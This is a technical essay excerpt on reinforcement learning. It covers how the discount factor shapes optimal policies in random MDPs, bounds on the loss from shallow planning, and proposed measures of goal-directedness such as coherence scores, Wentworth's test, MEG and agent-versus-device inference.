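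Step 2 is not true in general. Suppose that in the two-state world staying gives 0.3 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, and going gives 0.2 from either. The greedy policy settles in state 1. Although no reward is above 0.3, this policy is optimal at every discount factor, because the action with the higher immediate reward also leads to higher later rewards. At γ = 0.9 it scores 1.36, the highest score in that world.

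The numbers in step 3 are correct. With ten states and four actions, 262,144 of the 1,048,576 policies take a given action in a given state. But the count is the same for every action, including one that only a far-sighted agent would choose. URS also draws only policies that are optimal in all ten states, and almost every reward function has just one such policy.

The main problem is that step 5 does not follow from step 4. The score divides a policy's probability under URS by its probability under UPS. Being only one of the 262,144 policies that take action a in state s lowers both probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect a low ratio.

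The calculation at γ = 0 tests the conclusion directly. Agents with this discount factor are completely myopic, and every possible policy gets the neutral score of 1 under both URS and USS.

The relevant score is arguably the one calculated at γ = 0.9, since the aim is to recognise far-sighted agents. If so, the claim is partly right. Greedy agents with random rewards are equally likely to have any policy, so their average score is 1 at every γ. The average for policies that are optimal at the γ used for the score can't be lower than 1, because URS draws high-scoring policies more often. In the two-state world at γ = 0.9, this second average is 1.27.

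The gap is larger with ten states. Near γ = 1, the average score of optimal policies is at least 4, while 76% of greedy policies take two or more self-loops and score 0. A typical greedy policy therefore scores low by a far-sighted standard because it stays in self-loops that a patient agent would leave, not because it shares its actions with many other policies.

The coherence score gives an observer evidence about an agent's horizon. Suppose the observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be greedy or patient (γ close to 1), and sees that its policy has at most one self-loop. This is true of all patient policies and 24% of greedy ones, so the probability that the agent is patient rises from 50% to 80%. This inference depends on random transition rewards. Greedy and random policies have the same distribution of scores, so the score distinguishes patient agents from random ones just as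 well, but it cannot distinguish greedy agents from random ones.

### Averaging over environments

Averaging over many environments can remove the differences between policies at every discount factor. This happens if the actions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards and outcomes of any two actions in any state gives an equally likely environment and reward function. For any two policies, each a list of action numbers, we can swap the two actions they take in every state where they differ. This turns each environment and reward function for which the first policy is optimal into an equally likely pair for which the second is optimal. The two policies are therefore optimal equally often, whatever γ is.

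In the two-state world, shuffling the action numbers separately in each state makes the actions exchangeable. The policy "take action 1 in both states" then means staying in both states with probability 1/4, pacing with probability 1/4 and settling with probability 1/2. At γ = 0.9, its average score is (0.12 + 1.17 + 2 × 1.36)/4 = 1. Every other list of action numbers also has an average score of 1.

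So a classifier can learn nothing from action numbers alone, unless the generator always gave the self-loop the same number. In that case the actions would not be exchangeable, and the classifier could use the list of action numbers to work out how many self-loops the policy takes.

The symmetry also affects how to interpret the "roughly uniform" distribution of optimal policies that Xu and Rivera found in MDPs with random transition probabilities. If they had generated a new environment for each of their 10,000 reward functions, symmetry would have made the distribution uniform at any γ, and the finding would provide no evidence about the score. But they found a slightly weaker result for random deterministic MDPs, where new environments would also have given a uniform distribution. This suggests that they kept each environment fixed while they varied the rewards.

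Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, use the same kind of swap to answer a different question, which is how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. They use this to measure how much information about the world an agent needs to succeed. In their model, the observer knows the reward function, which depends only on the state, but knows nothing about the transitions and so treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

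In their proof, they first show that for any reward function that is not constant, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Then, for any two policies, they swap the transition probabilities of the actions on which the policies differ. This swap preserves volume in the space of environments and turns every environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is. With n states and m actions, the mⁿ policies therefore divide that space into parts of equal volume, so learning which policy is optimal gives n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

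For ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits, or two bits per state to identify the best of four actions. The result holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 and for average reward. It even holds for an agent that maximises only its next reward, provided it might start in any state. A completely myopic policy therefore reveals as many bits about the environment as a patient one, but those bits are about different things, because the myopic policy depends only on where each action leads next.

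Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to other beliefs about the environment that stay the same when the actions are relabelled. They leave rewards that depend on actions to future work, and the theorem covers only deterministic policies without memory.

The coherence score measures what an observer who does not know the rewards can learn from a policy. If the actions are exchangeable, all mⁿ policies are equally likely before the observer learns anything about the environment. Once the observer knows the environment, each policy has its probability under URS. The mutual information between the policy and the environment is therefore the average base-2 logarithm of the score over solved policies.

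In the two-state world with shuffled action numbers, an observer who knows which state has the higher reward learns 2 bits from the optimal policy. They can tell which action means "stay" in each state, because the agent must end up staying in the better one. If the rewards are on the states but the observer doesn't know them, the observer learns only 1 bit, at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. They can tell that the agent stays in one state and leaves the other, but not which state it stays in.

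When the transition rewards are unknown, an observer learns nothing from the policy at γ = 0, 0.05 bits at γ = 0.5, 0.28 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.42 bits in the limit as γ approaches 1. The value at γ = 0.9 is only about two thirds of the limiting value. At γ = 0.9, staying in both states is still optimal for about 3% of reward functions, so the observer can't rule it out as they can in the limit.

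## How much the discount factor matters in random decision processes

Someone who wants a far-sighted policy but plans with γ = 0.9 may get a policy that differs from the far-sighted one in a single state or in most states. In the worst case, it loses nearly the whole return. In random MDPs where each action can lead to many different states, it usually loses very little, because the future has little effect on which action is best.

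### The worst case

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the aim is to do well at γ = 0.99. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, define the planning loss as the return that a policy gives up, measured at the intended discount factor and from the worst starting state. If the planner has a perfect model of the environment but uses γ instead of the intended γ′, their bound on the loss is

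(γ′ − γ) / [(1−γ′)(1−γ)] = 1/(1−γ′) − 1/(1−γ).

For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the bound is 100 − 10 = 90. The largest possible return at 0.99 is 100, so the bound rules out only losses of more than 90% of that maximum.

The bound is so weak because its proof uses nothing about the environment except the range of the rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 gives every later reward more weight, and the extra weights add up to 90. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, any policy's value rises by between 0 and 90. At 0.9, the far-sighted policy is worth no more than the policy that is optimal for that discount factor, so at 0.99 it can be ahead by at most 90.

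Some environments come close to this limit. For example, an environment with only 15 states can have one path that gives a reward of 1 for seven steps and nothing afterwards, and another that gives nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step from then on. At γ = 0.9 the first path is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so an agent using that discount factor takes the first. At γ = 0.99 the paths are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent's choice loses 86 out of a possible 100.

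### Two properties that limit the loss

Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), looked for features of an MDP that guarantee a smaller loss when the planner's model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions, and some on both. Two of them are enough for a useful bound:

- The value variation, κ, is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states, calculated at the γ used for planning.
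- The action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action affects where the agent goes next. For two actions in the same state, take the difference between their probabilities of leading to each state, ignore the signs and add up. δ is the largest such sum in the MDP.

δ is 0 if actions have no influence on the next state, and it reaches its maximum of 2 if two actions in some state can never lead to the same next state. A deterministic MDP therefore has δ = 2 if at least one state has actions that lead to different next states.

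Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate the bound of Jiang, Singh and Tewari as

loss ≤ (δ/2) κ (γ′−γ) / [(1−γ′)(1 − γ′(1−δ/2))].

With δ = 2, γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, this comes to 9κ.

The proof has three steps.

1. A policy's value at γ′ equals its value at γ plus a weighted sum of the γ-values of the states it will visit. The state reached after k steps has weight (γ′−γ)γ′ᵏ⁻¹.
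2. The policy optimal at γ is at least as good as any other on the first part. It can fall behind only by visiting states with lower values.
3. After k steps, two policies can have steered the agent apart with probability at most 1 − (1−δ/2)ᵏ, and being in a worse state costs at most κ. Adding this up over all k gives the bound.

If actions don't affect which states the agent visits, the greedy policy is optimal at every discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a product recommendation system in which today's recommendation has no effect on later ones. If all states are worth nearly the same, the agent loses little even if it steers itself to the wrong ones.

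Weak control over the transitions helps less than one might expect. The table gives the bound for planning at 0.9 when 0.99 is meant.

| δ | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9κ |
| 1 | 8.9κ |
| 0.2 | 8.3κ |
| 0.02 | 4.5κ |
| 0.002 | 0.8κ |

With δ = 0.2, each action shifts at most a tenth of the probability from some next states to others, yet the bound falls by less than a tenth. At γ′ = 0.99, small influences can build up over about a hundred steps. The bound shrinks substantially only when δ is well below 0.1.

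κ is more useful, and one can often bound it by looking at a map. In a deterministic MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps, no state can be worth less than γᴰ times the value of the best one, because the agent could simply go there. So κ is at most (1−γᴰ)/(1−γ), and the loss from planning at 0.9 is at most 90 × (1 − 0.9ᴰ). That is 9 if every state is one step from every other, 24 if D is 3, and 55 if D is 9, the longest possible in a connected graph of ten states. Small, well-connected graphs therefore limit the damage even though their actions have full control.

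For the three rooms, κ at γ = 0.9 is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, which gives a bound of 17. The true loss is zero, since the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is already Blackwell-optimal. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by calculating δ only over states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies choose differently. Their bound is zero whenever the two policies agree, but calculating it requires knowing both policies, and anyone who knows both can measure the loss directly.

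### When every action can lead anywhere

These bounds cover the worst case for a given κ and δ. To see what is typical, we can consider a dense random MDP with ten states and four actions. Each action's probabilities of leading to each state are drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, so all possible sets of probabilities are equally likely. Each state-action pair has a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

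An agent comparing two actions adds the difference in immediate reward to γ times the difference in expected future value. The rough calculation below compares the typical sizes of these two terms, measured by their standard deviations.

1. A reward between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58. The difference between two such rewards has one of 0.82.
2. The value of a state depends mostly on its best immediate reward, because the future looks much the same from everywhere. The best of four rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so this is roughly how much state values vary.
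3. An action's expected future value is an average of the ten state values with random weights. For n states, the difference between two such averages is typically √(2/(n+1)) times as large as the variation in the values themselves. For ten states the factor is 0.43.
4. At γ = 0.9, the future term is therefore about 0.9 × 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.13.

So the immediate term is more than six times as large as the future term. The best immediate reward in a state beats the second best by 0.4 on average, so a future term of 0.13 seldom changes which action is best. An optimal policy at γ = 0.9 differs from the greedy policy in about one of the ten states, and in roughly a third of these MDPs the two policies are identical.

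Raising γ from 0.9 towards 1 makes the future term only about a ninth larger, which changes the best action in about 1% of states. So in roughly nine out of ten of these MDPs, the optimal policy at 0.9 is already Blackwell-optimal. Such a policy is in one sense as far-sighted as possible, but mainly because its actions have few long-term consequences to plan for.

Planning with a short horizon loses even less reward than one would expect from these frequencies, since the best action changes only where two actions are nearly equal. By the same approximation, a greedy agent loses about 0.01 per step out of an average reward of about 0.6, or between 1% and 2%. Planning at 0.9 instead of near 1 loses about 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. By comparison, the bound allows a loss of around 9, since κ is about 1 here and δ is large enough for the bound to be close to 9κ.

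With more states, each action averages over more values, so the future term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of states. The table gives the estimate for larger dense MDPs with four actions.

| States | Typical future term (immediate term: 0.82) | States where the policy at 0.9 is not greedy | Chance that the policy at 0.9 is Blackwell-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 10% | about 90% |
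| 100 | 0.04 | 3% | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 1% | about 30% |

The trends in the last two columns are compatible, though they seem to conflict. As the MDP grows, the optimal action depends on future reward in a smaller share of states, but there are more states in which it could change with γ, and a single change is enough to stop the policy from being Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor therefore tends to rise with the size of the MDP, even as the choice of γ matters less for the reward.

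The estimate assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it also depends on the next state, the immediate term becomes an average over ten draws and shrinks too, but so do the differences in state value. The future term is then about a fifth of the immediate term, which is close to the original estimate. In either case, optimal policies in dense MDPs mostly follow random immediate rewards, which fits the "roughly uniform" spread that Xu and Rivera reported for Dirichlet transitions.

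### Fewer destinations

The future matters more when each action leads to only a few states, because there is less averaging over next states. Suppose there are still ten states, four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, but each action leads to a few states chosen at random, with random probabilities. The same rough method gives the following at γ = 0.9.

| States an action can lead to | Typical future term | Share of states where the optimal action is not the greedy one |
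|---|---|---|
| Ten (Dirichlet) | 0.13 | a tenth |
| Five | 0.18 | an eighth |
| Three | 0.26 | a fifth |
| One (deterministic) | 0.5 | a third |

In the deterministic case, the future term is more than half the size of the immediate one. The figures in that row are the least reliable, because the method treats the values of different states as independent and so ignores loops. Loops make the future matter more, because an agent can keep collecting a good reward by staying in a loop that contains it. The agent cannot do this if its actions send it to random states.

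Xu and Rivera's main experiment used deterministic MDPs with guaranteed self-loops, where γ has a large effect. By the earlier estimate, an optimal policy in these MDPs takes about 1.7 fewer self-loops near γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so its action must differ in at least that many of the ten states on average. Their results at γ = 0.9 are therefore a poor guide to MDPs with dense random transitions, and results from those MDPs are a poor guide to deterministic ones with self-loops.

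### Measured Blackwell discount factors

Lefebvre and Durand measured the discount factor γ above which the optimal policy stops changing in random MDPs. They generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to three states. They drew the three probabilities uniformly and rescaled them to add up to 1, and drew a reward between 0 and 1 for every state-action pair. For each MDP, they started at γ = 1 and lowered it in steps of 0.01 until the optimal policy changed.

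They show the Blackwell discount factors only as a graph and don't state what share of them are below 0.9. The method used above gives an estimate of around 85%. In these MDPs, the future term at γ = 0.9 is typically 0.19 and the immediate term 0.41. The optimal policy at 0.9 should differ from the greedy one in about 13% of states and should be exactly greedy in about a quarter of MDPs. So a discount factor of 0.9 is high enough to give a Blackwell optimal policy in most of these MDPs, and a discount factor of 0 would be enough in many of them.

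A search in steps of 0.01 can miss a pair of changes that cancel out between two neighbouring values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik constructed MDPs that have such pairs, but the pairs should be rare when the rewards are random.

Lefebvre and Durand then limited what the agent could observe. They combined the ten states into eight, six, four or two groups, or a single group, so that the agent could not tell apart states in the same group, and had it plan with the average rewards and transitions of each group. The fewer the groups, the lower the Blackwell discount factors tended to be. With a single group, every action leads back to the same observation, so δ is 0 and γ = 0 is enough.

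They also measured how much value a policy optimal at a lower γ loses relative to the Blackwell-optimal policy. This loss fell as γ rose, but it fell less for agents that could distinguish fewer groups of states. Lefebvre and Durand prove that grouping states in this way can never increase δ. It usually also reduces κ, because averages over several states differ less than the states themselves do. At high discount factors, however, they found some cases where κ increased.

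### Counting the policies that could be optimal

Another way to measure the influence of γ is to fix the rewards, let the transitions vary, and count how many policies can be optimal. Jiang and colleagues prove that this number never falls as γ rises. If there are no ties, only the greedy policy can be optimal at γ = 0. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies. If the best available reward differs between at least two states, at least mⁿ⁻² of them can be optimal once γ is high enough.

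Their proof that the number never falls also shows that a discount factor describes a long or short horizon only relative to how fast things happen. An MDP with γ = 0.9 can be slowed down so that each action has its usual effect with probability 1/11 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, still collecting the reward for that action. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slowed MDP is worth exactly ten times its original value, so the same policies are optimal. Any policy that can be optimal at 0.9 can therefore also be optimal at 0.99, in a slower MDP.

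The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the number grows between the two extremes. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated this by simulation in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their MDPs had ten states, two actions, five possible destinations per action and the same reward function. At each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, they repeatedly generated random transitions, solved the MDP and recorded the policy, stopping when 5,000 draws in a row produced no new policy.

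They found that the number grows gradually with γ and approximate it by 11eᵞ − 10. This gives 1 policy at γ = 0, 8 at 0.5, 17 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.99, out of 1,024. On this measure, a planner with γ = 0.9 has most of the variety available at 0.99.

But the formula covers only the policies that random transitions tend to make optimal, and other transitions can make more policies optimal. In the construction used by Jiang and colleagues, the policy's action always leads to the state with the highest reward, where the agent stays, and any other action leads to a trap with a lower reward. The policy is then optimal if γ/(1−γ) times the gap between the two rewards is more than 1, since no immediate reward can outweigh that. At γ = 0.9, a gap of about 0.11 is enough. With ten states and uniform rewards, the gap between the best state and the worst is typically about 0.7, so at least 2⁸ = 256 policies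 can be optimal at γ = 0.9, about fifteen times as many as the formula gives.

Random sampling almost never finds those transitions, because it would have to draw nearly deterministic actions for ten states, all favouring the same policy. The low count is further evidence that a far-sighted agent has little to exploit in typical random MDPs, although the theorem shows that it has a great deal to exploit in specially arranged ones.

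Arumugam and colleagues also ran only ten rounds of value iteration for each MDP, which amounts to planning ten steps ahead, a tenth of the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. Stopping this early probably changed few of the policies in MDPs like these, because the agent's starting state stops mattering after a few random moves.

### Why a lower discount factor can do better

So far the planner has known the environment exactly, which means a lower γ could save computing time but could not improve the policy. When the planner has to learn the transitions from data, a lower γ can produce a policy that earns more reward, even when evaluated with the higher γ.

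Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions, five possible next states per action and rewards between 0 and 1. For each MDP, they generated data by letting an agent act at random for 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps, and repeated this 1,000 times for each amount of data. From the data they estimated the average reward and the transition probabilities of every state-action pair. They then solved the estimated MDP at discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured how well each resulting policy did in the true MDP, always using γ = 0.99 for the evaluation.

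As γ increased, the loss first fell and then rose, and the γ with the smallest loss was usually well below 0.99. With more data, the losses shrank and the best γ increased. This was true on average and in almost every individual MDP.

The pattern arises because a model estimated from little data exaggerates how much the choice of action affects the future. Five runs of ten steps give 50 observations for 20 state-action pairs, or 2.5 each. If an action can lead to five states and the agent has seen it lead to two, the estimated model treats it as leading only to those two, so the model looks more like a sparse MDP than the true process does. With 2.5 observations per pair, the random error in the estimated future term has nearly twice the variance of the true differences. With 25 per pair, it has less than a fifth of their variance.

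The planner should weight the estimated future term by how much of it reflects real differences rather than noise. The usual rule for combining a signal with noise multiplies the estimate by about 0.36 with five runs and 0.85 with fifty, and lowering γ has roughly the same effect. The immediate term needs no such correction because rewards are much easier to learn, with a single observation accurate to within about 0.1.

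In the experiment, the best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on the amount of data. The upper end is lower than this calculation suggests, probably because of ties. All discount factors above the point where the optimal policy last changes give the same result, and Jiang and colleagues chose at random among equally good ones. Even with a perfect model, this procedure would give an average of only about 0.7 in MDPs of this kind. The average best γ therefore understates how far ahead a planner with good data can usefully look. The rise and fall of the loss is more reliable evidence, since ties don't affect it.

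Jiang and colleagues derive a bound that includes both effects. Write H for the intended effective horizon, h for the horizon used in planning and N for the number of observations of each state-action pair. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability

loss ≤ H − h + 2h² × √(L/2N),

where L is the logarithm of a number that grows with the numbers of states, actions and possibly optimal policies, and with the confidence required. The first part, H − h, is the earlier bound for a perfect model. The last term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the square of the planning horizon.

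With L held constant, the bound is smallest when N = 8h²L, so the horizon that minimizes it grows with the square root of the amount of data. For ten states and two actions, with the policy counts from Arumugam and colleagues and 99% confidence, minimizing the bound means looking beyond the next reward only with more than about 66 observations of each state-action pair. The minimizing γ reaches 0.9 at about 9,000 observations per pair and the full 0.99 at about 900,000. In the experiments, 2.5 observations per pair were enough to make some planning worthwhile. The bound correctly implies that more data justifies a longer horizon, but it greatly overestimates how much data is needed.

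One can find a good γ without knowing the true MDP. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two and checked the result on the third. No single γ worked best for all amounts of data, but choosing γ this way gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ for each amount.

They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. They tested it on RockSample, a problem in which a robot explores a grid and has to work out which rocks are worth collecting. The planner simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before acting. In each case an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

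### Later work on learned models

Other restrictions on the planner have the same effect as a lower γ. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with γ fixed at 0.99 and a planner that assumed it would act at random some fraction of the time. The results were close to the reverse of those for γ. A moderate amount of assumed randomness gave the best policies, and the best amount fell as the data increased. Lowering γ and assuming randomness both stop the planner from relying on long chains of events that exist only in its model. A planner may therefore do better with a low γ even though distant rewards matter just as much as before.

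Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2020) give further theoretical support for treating γ as a limit on complexity. They show that the Rademacher complexity of the set of all optimal value functions, which measures how easily the set can fit random noise, depends on the planning horizon and not on the number of states or actions. Jiang and colleagues had applied the same measure to policies and found in simulations that it rose steadily with γ.

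Knowledge from related tasks can replace some of the missing data. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, study an agent that faces a series of MDPs with similar transitions and gets only a few observations of each. The agent averages its observations from earlier tasks and combines this average with its data on the new one. In a random MDP with ten states and two actions, they first gave the planner part of the correct average model. With the same amount of new data, the more weight the planner put on this model, the smaller its loss and the higher its best γ. Their bound implies that the agent can lengthen its horizon as it completes more tasks, especially if the tasks are alike.

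The best γ also depends on which part of the environment the agent models poorly. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, separate what an agent controls from outside influences that it can only observe, such as the arrival of patients at a hospital. They assume the agent knows how its own actions work but has a poor model of the outside influences. The part of their bound that comes from this poor model is proportional to γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. It also grows with the model's error and with how much the influences affect the rewards and transitions.

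They tested this on random MDPs with the states arranged in a ring and some extra connections. An outside signal switched at random between two settings, one of which partly or completely reversed the effects of the two actions. The best γ was lower when the reversal was stronger or when the agent's model of the signal was worse. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that an agent should use different discount factors in different situations, with a longer horizon where it can predict the outside influences well. They prove that, if the loss curves sharply enough around its minimum, situations with similar long-run consequences have similar best discount factors.

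## Other measures of goal-directedness and whether they register the horizon

Xu and Rivera's score is one of several measures of how goal-directed a policy is. The others mostly differ from it on pacing, the policy of moving back and forth between two states forever. In the two-state world with random transition rewards, pacing is optimal for 29% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 and has a coherence score of 1.17, which is above neutral, but it counts as aimless under the other measures. When the rewards are unknown, none of them reliably distinguishes a short-sighted optimiser from a far-sighted one.

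### Goals at a distance

Wentworth (2024) develops the test behind the earlier comment on the March post in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. The test is only whether a policy makes sense as an attempt to reach a good final state, and nothing that happens on the way counts.

One of Wentworth's examples is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99, and only the last number scores. From 23, the player can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. With five turns left, 23 is therefore worth as much as the best of those four numbers with four turns left. In general,

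V(state, now) = max over actions of V(next state, one step later).

This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. It holds for any final scores, so an observer can check it without knowing the scores. A policy passes if its choices are optimal for some set of final scores that are not all equal.

The test would rule nothing out if it allowed a payoff at every step. Wentworth shows that one can then choose payoffs to fit any value function, much as one can choose rewards that make the same policy optimal at any discount factor.

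In the two-state world, only the settling policies pass. The pacing policy and the policy of staying put in both states fail because their choices fit only equal final values. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves that in deterministic environments, a policy fails exactly when contradictory choices like these link all the final states.

The result depends on which of Wentworth's two rules for ties is used. The strict rule requires an agent to choose at random between equally good actions, while the lenient rule only forbids choosing a worse action. Even settling fails the strict rule, because with two steps left the agent can still reach either state by the end, so both moves are equally good and it should choose between them at random.

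Under the lenient rule, pacing can count as goal-directed in a slightly larger world. In the three rooms, suppose the agent moves back and forth between A and B, and walks to B if it starts in C. This policy is optimal if A and B each have a final value of 1 and C has 0, so the agent counts as pursuing the goal of not being in C.

According to *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, if a policy that fails maximises anything, short-range objectives must dominate. This is true of where the rewards are, but it does not mean that the discount factor must be low. Pacing can be optimal even in the limit as γ approaches 1 if the moves themselves earn high enough rewards, so even a maximally patient agent can fail.

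Passing is only weak evidence of patience. In the two-state world, half of greedy policies settle in one state, compared with 68% of policies optimal at γ = 0.9 and 71% of those optimal as γ approaches 1.

Readers of Wentworth's post raised two other problems. One is that an agent can have a long-term goal and also care about how it gets there, like a person who wants to get out of debt but always act honourably. The test covers only agents that care only about how things end up.

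The other problem is that in some environments every deterministic policy passes. This happens when the agent can never return to an earlier state and only one path leads to each state. For any deterministic policy, we can then set the value of each final state to minus the number of times the agent must depart from the policy to get there, which makes following the policy always best. A language model that writes a text piece by piece is in such an environment, since it can produce any given text in only one way.

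### Regions without rewards

Most MDPs have rewards throughout, so Wentworth's test doesn't apply to them directly. Richard Ngo replied that one could draw a boundary around a region with no rewards and judge the policy only inside it. The agent then earns something only by leaving, or, equivalently, only by taking certain self-loops. Ngo suggested checking three things:

- whether the agent takes the shortest path to the exit it uses;
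- whether, for each pair of exits, there is a number k such that the agent always uses one unless the other is at least k steps closer;
- whether these preferences give a consistent ranking of all the exits.

A score based on these checks could allow a few contradictions.

Unlike Wentworth's test, this proposal allows discounting. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers an exit worth 1 to an exit worth 0.5 unless the second is at least seven steps closer, so k is 7. With the same rewards and a higher γ, k would be larger.

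But k also depends on the exits' rewards. An exit with reward r at distance d has discounted value rγᵈ, and squaring both γ and every reward squares all these values without changing their order. An agent with γ = 0.81 and exit rewards of 1 and 0.25 therefore makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 and 0.5. This means that preferences between exits alone cannot determine γ.

Ngo's checks also give a different result for staying put in both states of the two-state world. This policy passes with k = 1, since an agent that values two exits almost equally should take the nearer one. Pacing never uses an exit, so it can't be optimal if only the exits give a reward. The same is true of the policy of any patient agent whose best loop is longer than a self-loop, which by the earlier estimate happens in about a fifth of the ten-state graphs.

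### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to ascribe goals to a system if this helps to predict what it does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

MEG = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1/number of actions)].

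Here π_β models an agent that pursues U with a certain degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses better actions more reliably. The formula uses the β for which π_β best predicts the real policy, and measures how much better than chance that prediction is.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

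If the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a chosen class of utility functions.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must cross from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 at every other square.

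When an optimal policy was made to act at random 10% of the time, its MEG for the true rewards was 2.4. This fell to 0.2 at 50% and about 0.01 at 90%. The highest score over a class of utility functions on squares also fell across these three levels, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true rewards | Highest MEG over the class |
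|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The middle column falls mostly because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. With one goal square, the highest score should be at least 37.8 if the class includes the true rewards. It is lower because the neural network used in the search may miss the best utility function.

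### A greedy policy under MEG

MacDermott and colleagues add up utility over a fixed number of steps with no discount factor. But each step can have its own utility, so one can multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ. One can then compare a greedy policy with a patient one.

Suppose an agent starts in room A of the three-room example and makes ten decisions. The greedy policy stays in A, while the patient one goes to C and stays there. The highest possible score is 10 log 2, or 6.93.

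| Assumed utility | Stay in A | Go to C and stay |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards, γ = 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.02 |
| Original rewards, γ = 0.9 | about 2.0 | 6.93 |
| Original rewards, no discounting | about 1.5 | 6.93 |
| Unknown (any fixed reward for each room) | 6.93 | 6.93 |

If the rewards are known, MEG clearly distinguishes the two policies. The greedy policy still scores above zero when the assumed γ is too high, because staying in A earns more than moving at random. The patient policy scores the same at γ = 0.9 as without discounting, since it is optimal in both cases.

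If the utility is unknown, both policies get the maximum score, because a reward for being in A perfectly predicts the greedy policy and a reward for being in C perfectly predicts the patient one. MEG then shows that each agent behaves as if it had a goal, but not how far ahead it looks.

A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that this problem is quite general. If an agent can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome is at least as high as its MEG for the distant one. The proof assigns each nearer outcome the expected utility of what follows from it. An agent that pursues a goal for next week therefore also appears to pursue one for tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, because an observer doesn't have to watch for a week. But evidence of a short-term goal can't rule out a long-term one.

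### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with pure chance, which is an easy rival to beat. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a simple mechanical rule instead. In their terms, a device reacts to its inputs according to a fixed rule, while an agent maximises some utility function with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they calculate

P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour if agent) / [P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device)].

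Each probability on the right is a weighted average over possible goals or over possible rules. The classifier's output in Xu and Rivera's experiment has the same form, with random policies in place of devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid world with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device could react only to what was in front of it and to its last move, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ different rules. When a system ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device were more than 200 million to one. When a system went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to one.

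The method gave odds of nearly 100,000 to one that a system was an agent even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. Random movement fits both the agent and device descriptions badly, and the method gave it a 92% probability of being a device.

The same method works in the two-state world. Suppose the possible goals are being in state 1 and being in state 2, a device is any rule based on the present state, and the observer sees ten steps from each starting state. The table compares the result with the other measures. Here, MEG uses a fixed reward for each state and weights both starting states equally.

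| Policy | Coherence score at γ = 0.9 | Wentworth's test (lenient rule) | MEG per step (maximum 0.69) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in one state | 1.36 | passes | 0.69 | 66% |
| Pace | 1.17 | fails | 0 | 0.003% |
| Stay put in both | 0.12 | fails | 0 | 0.003% |

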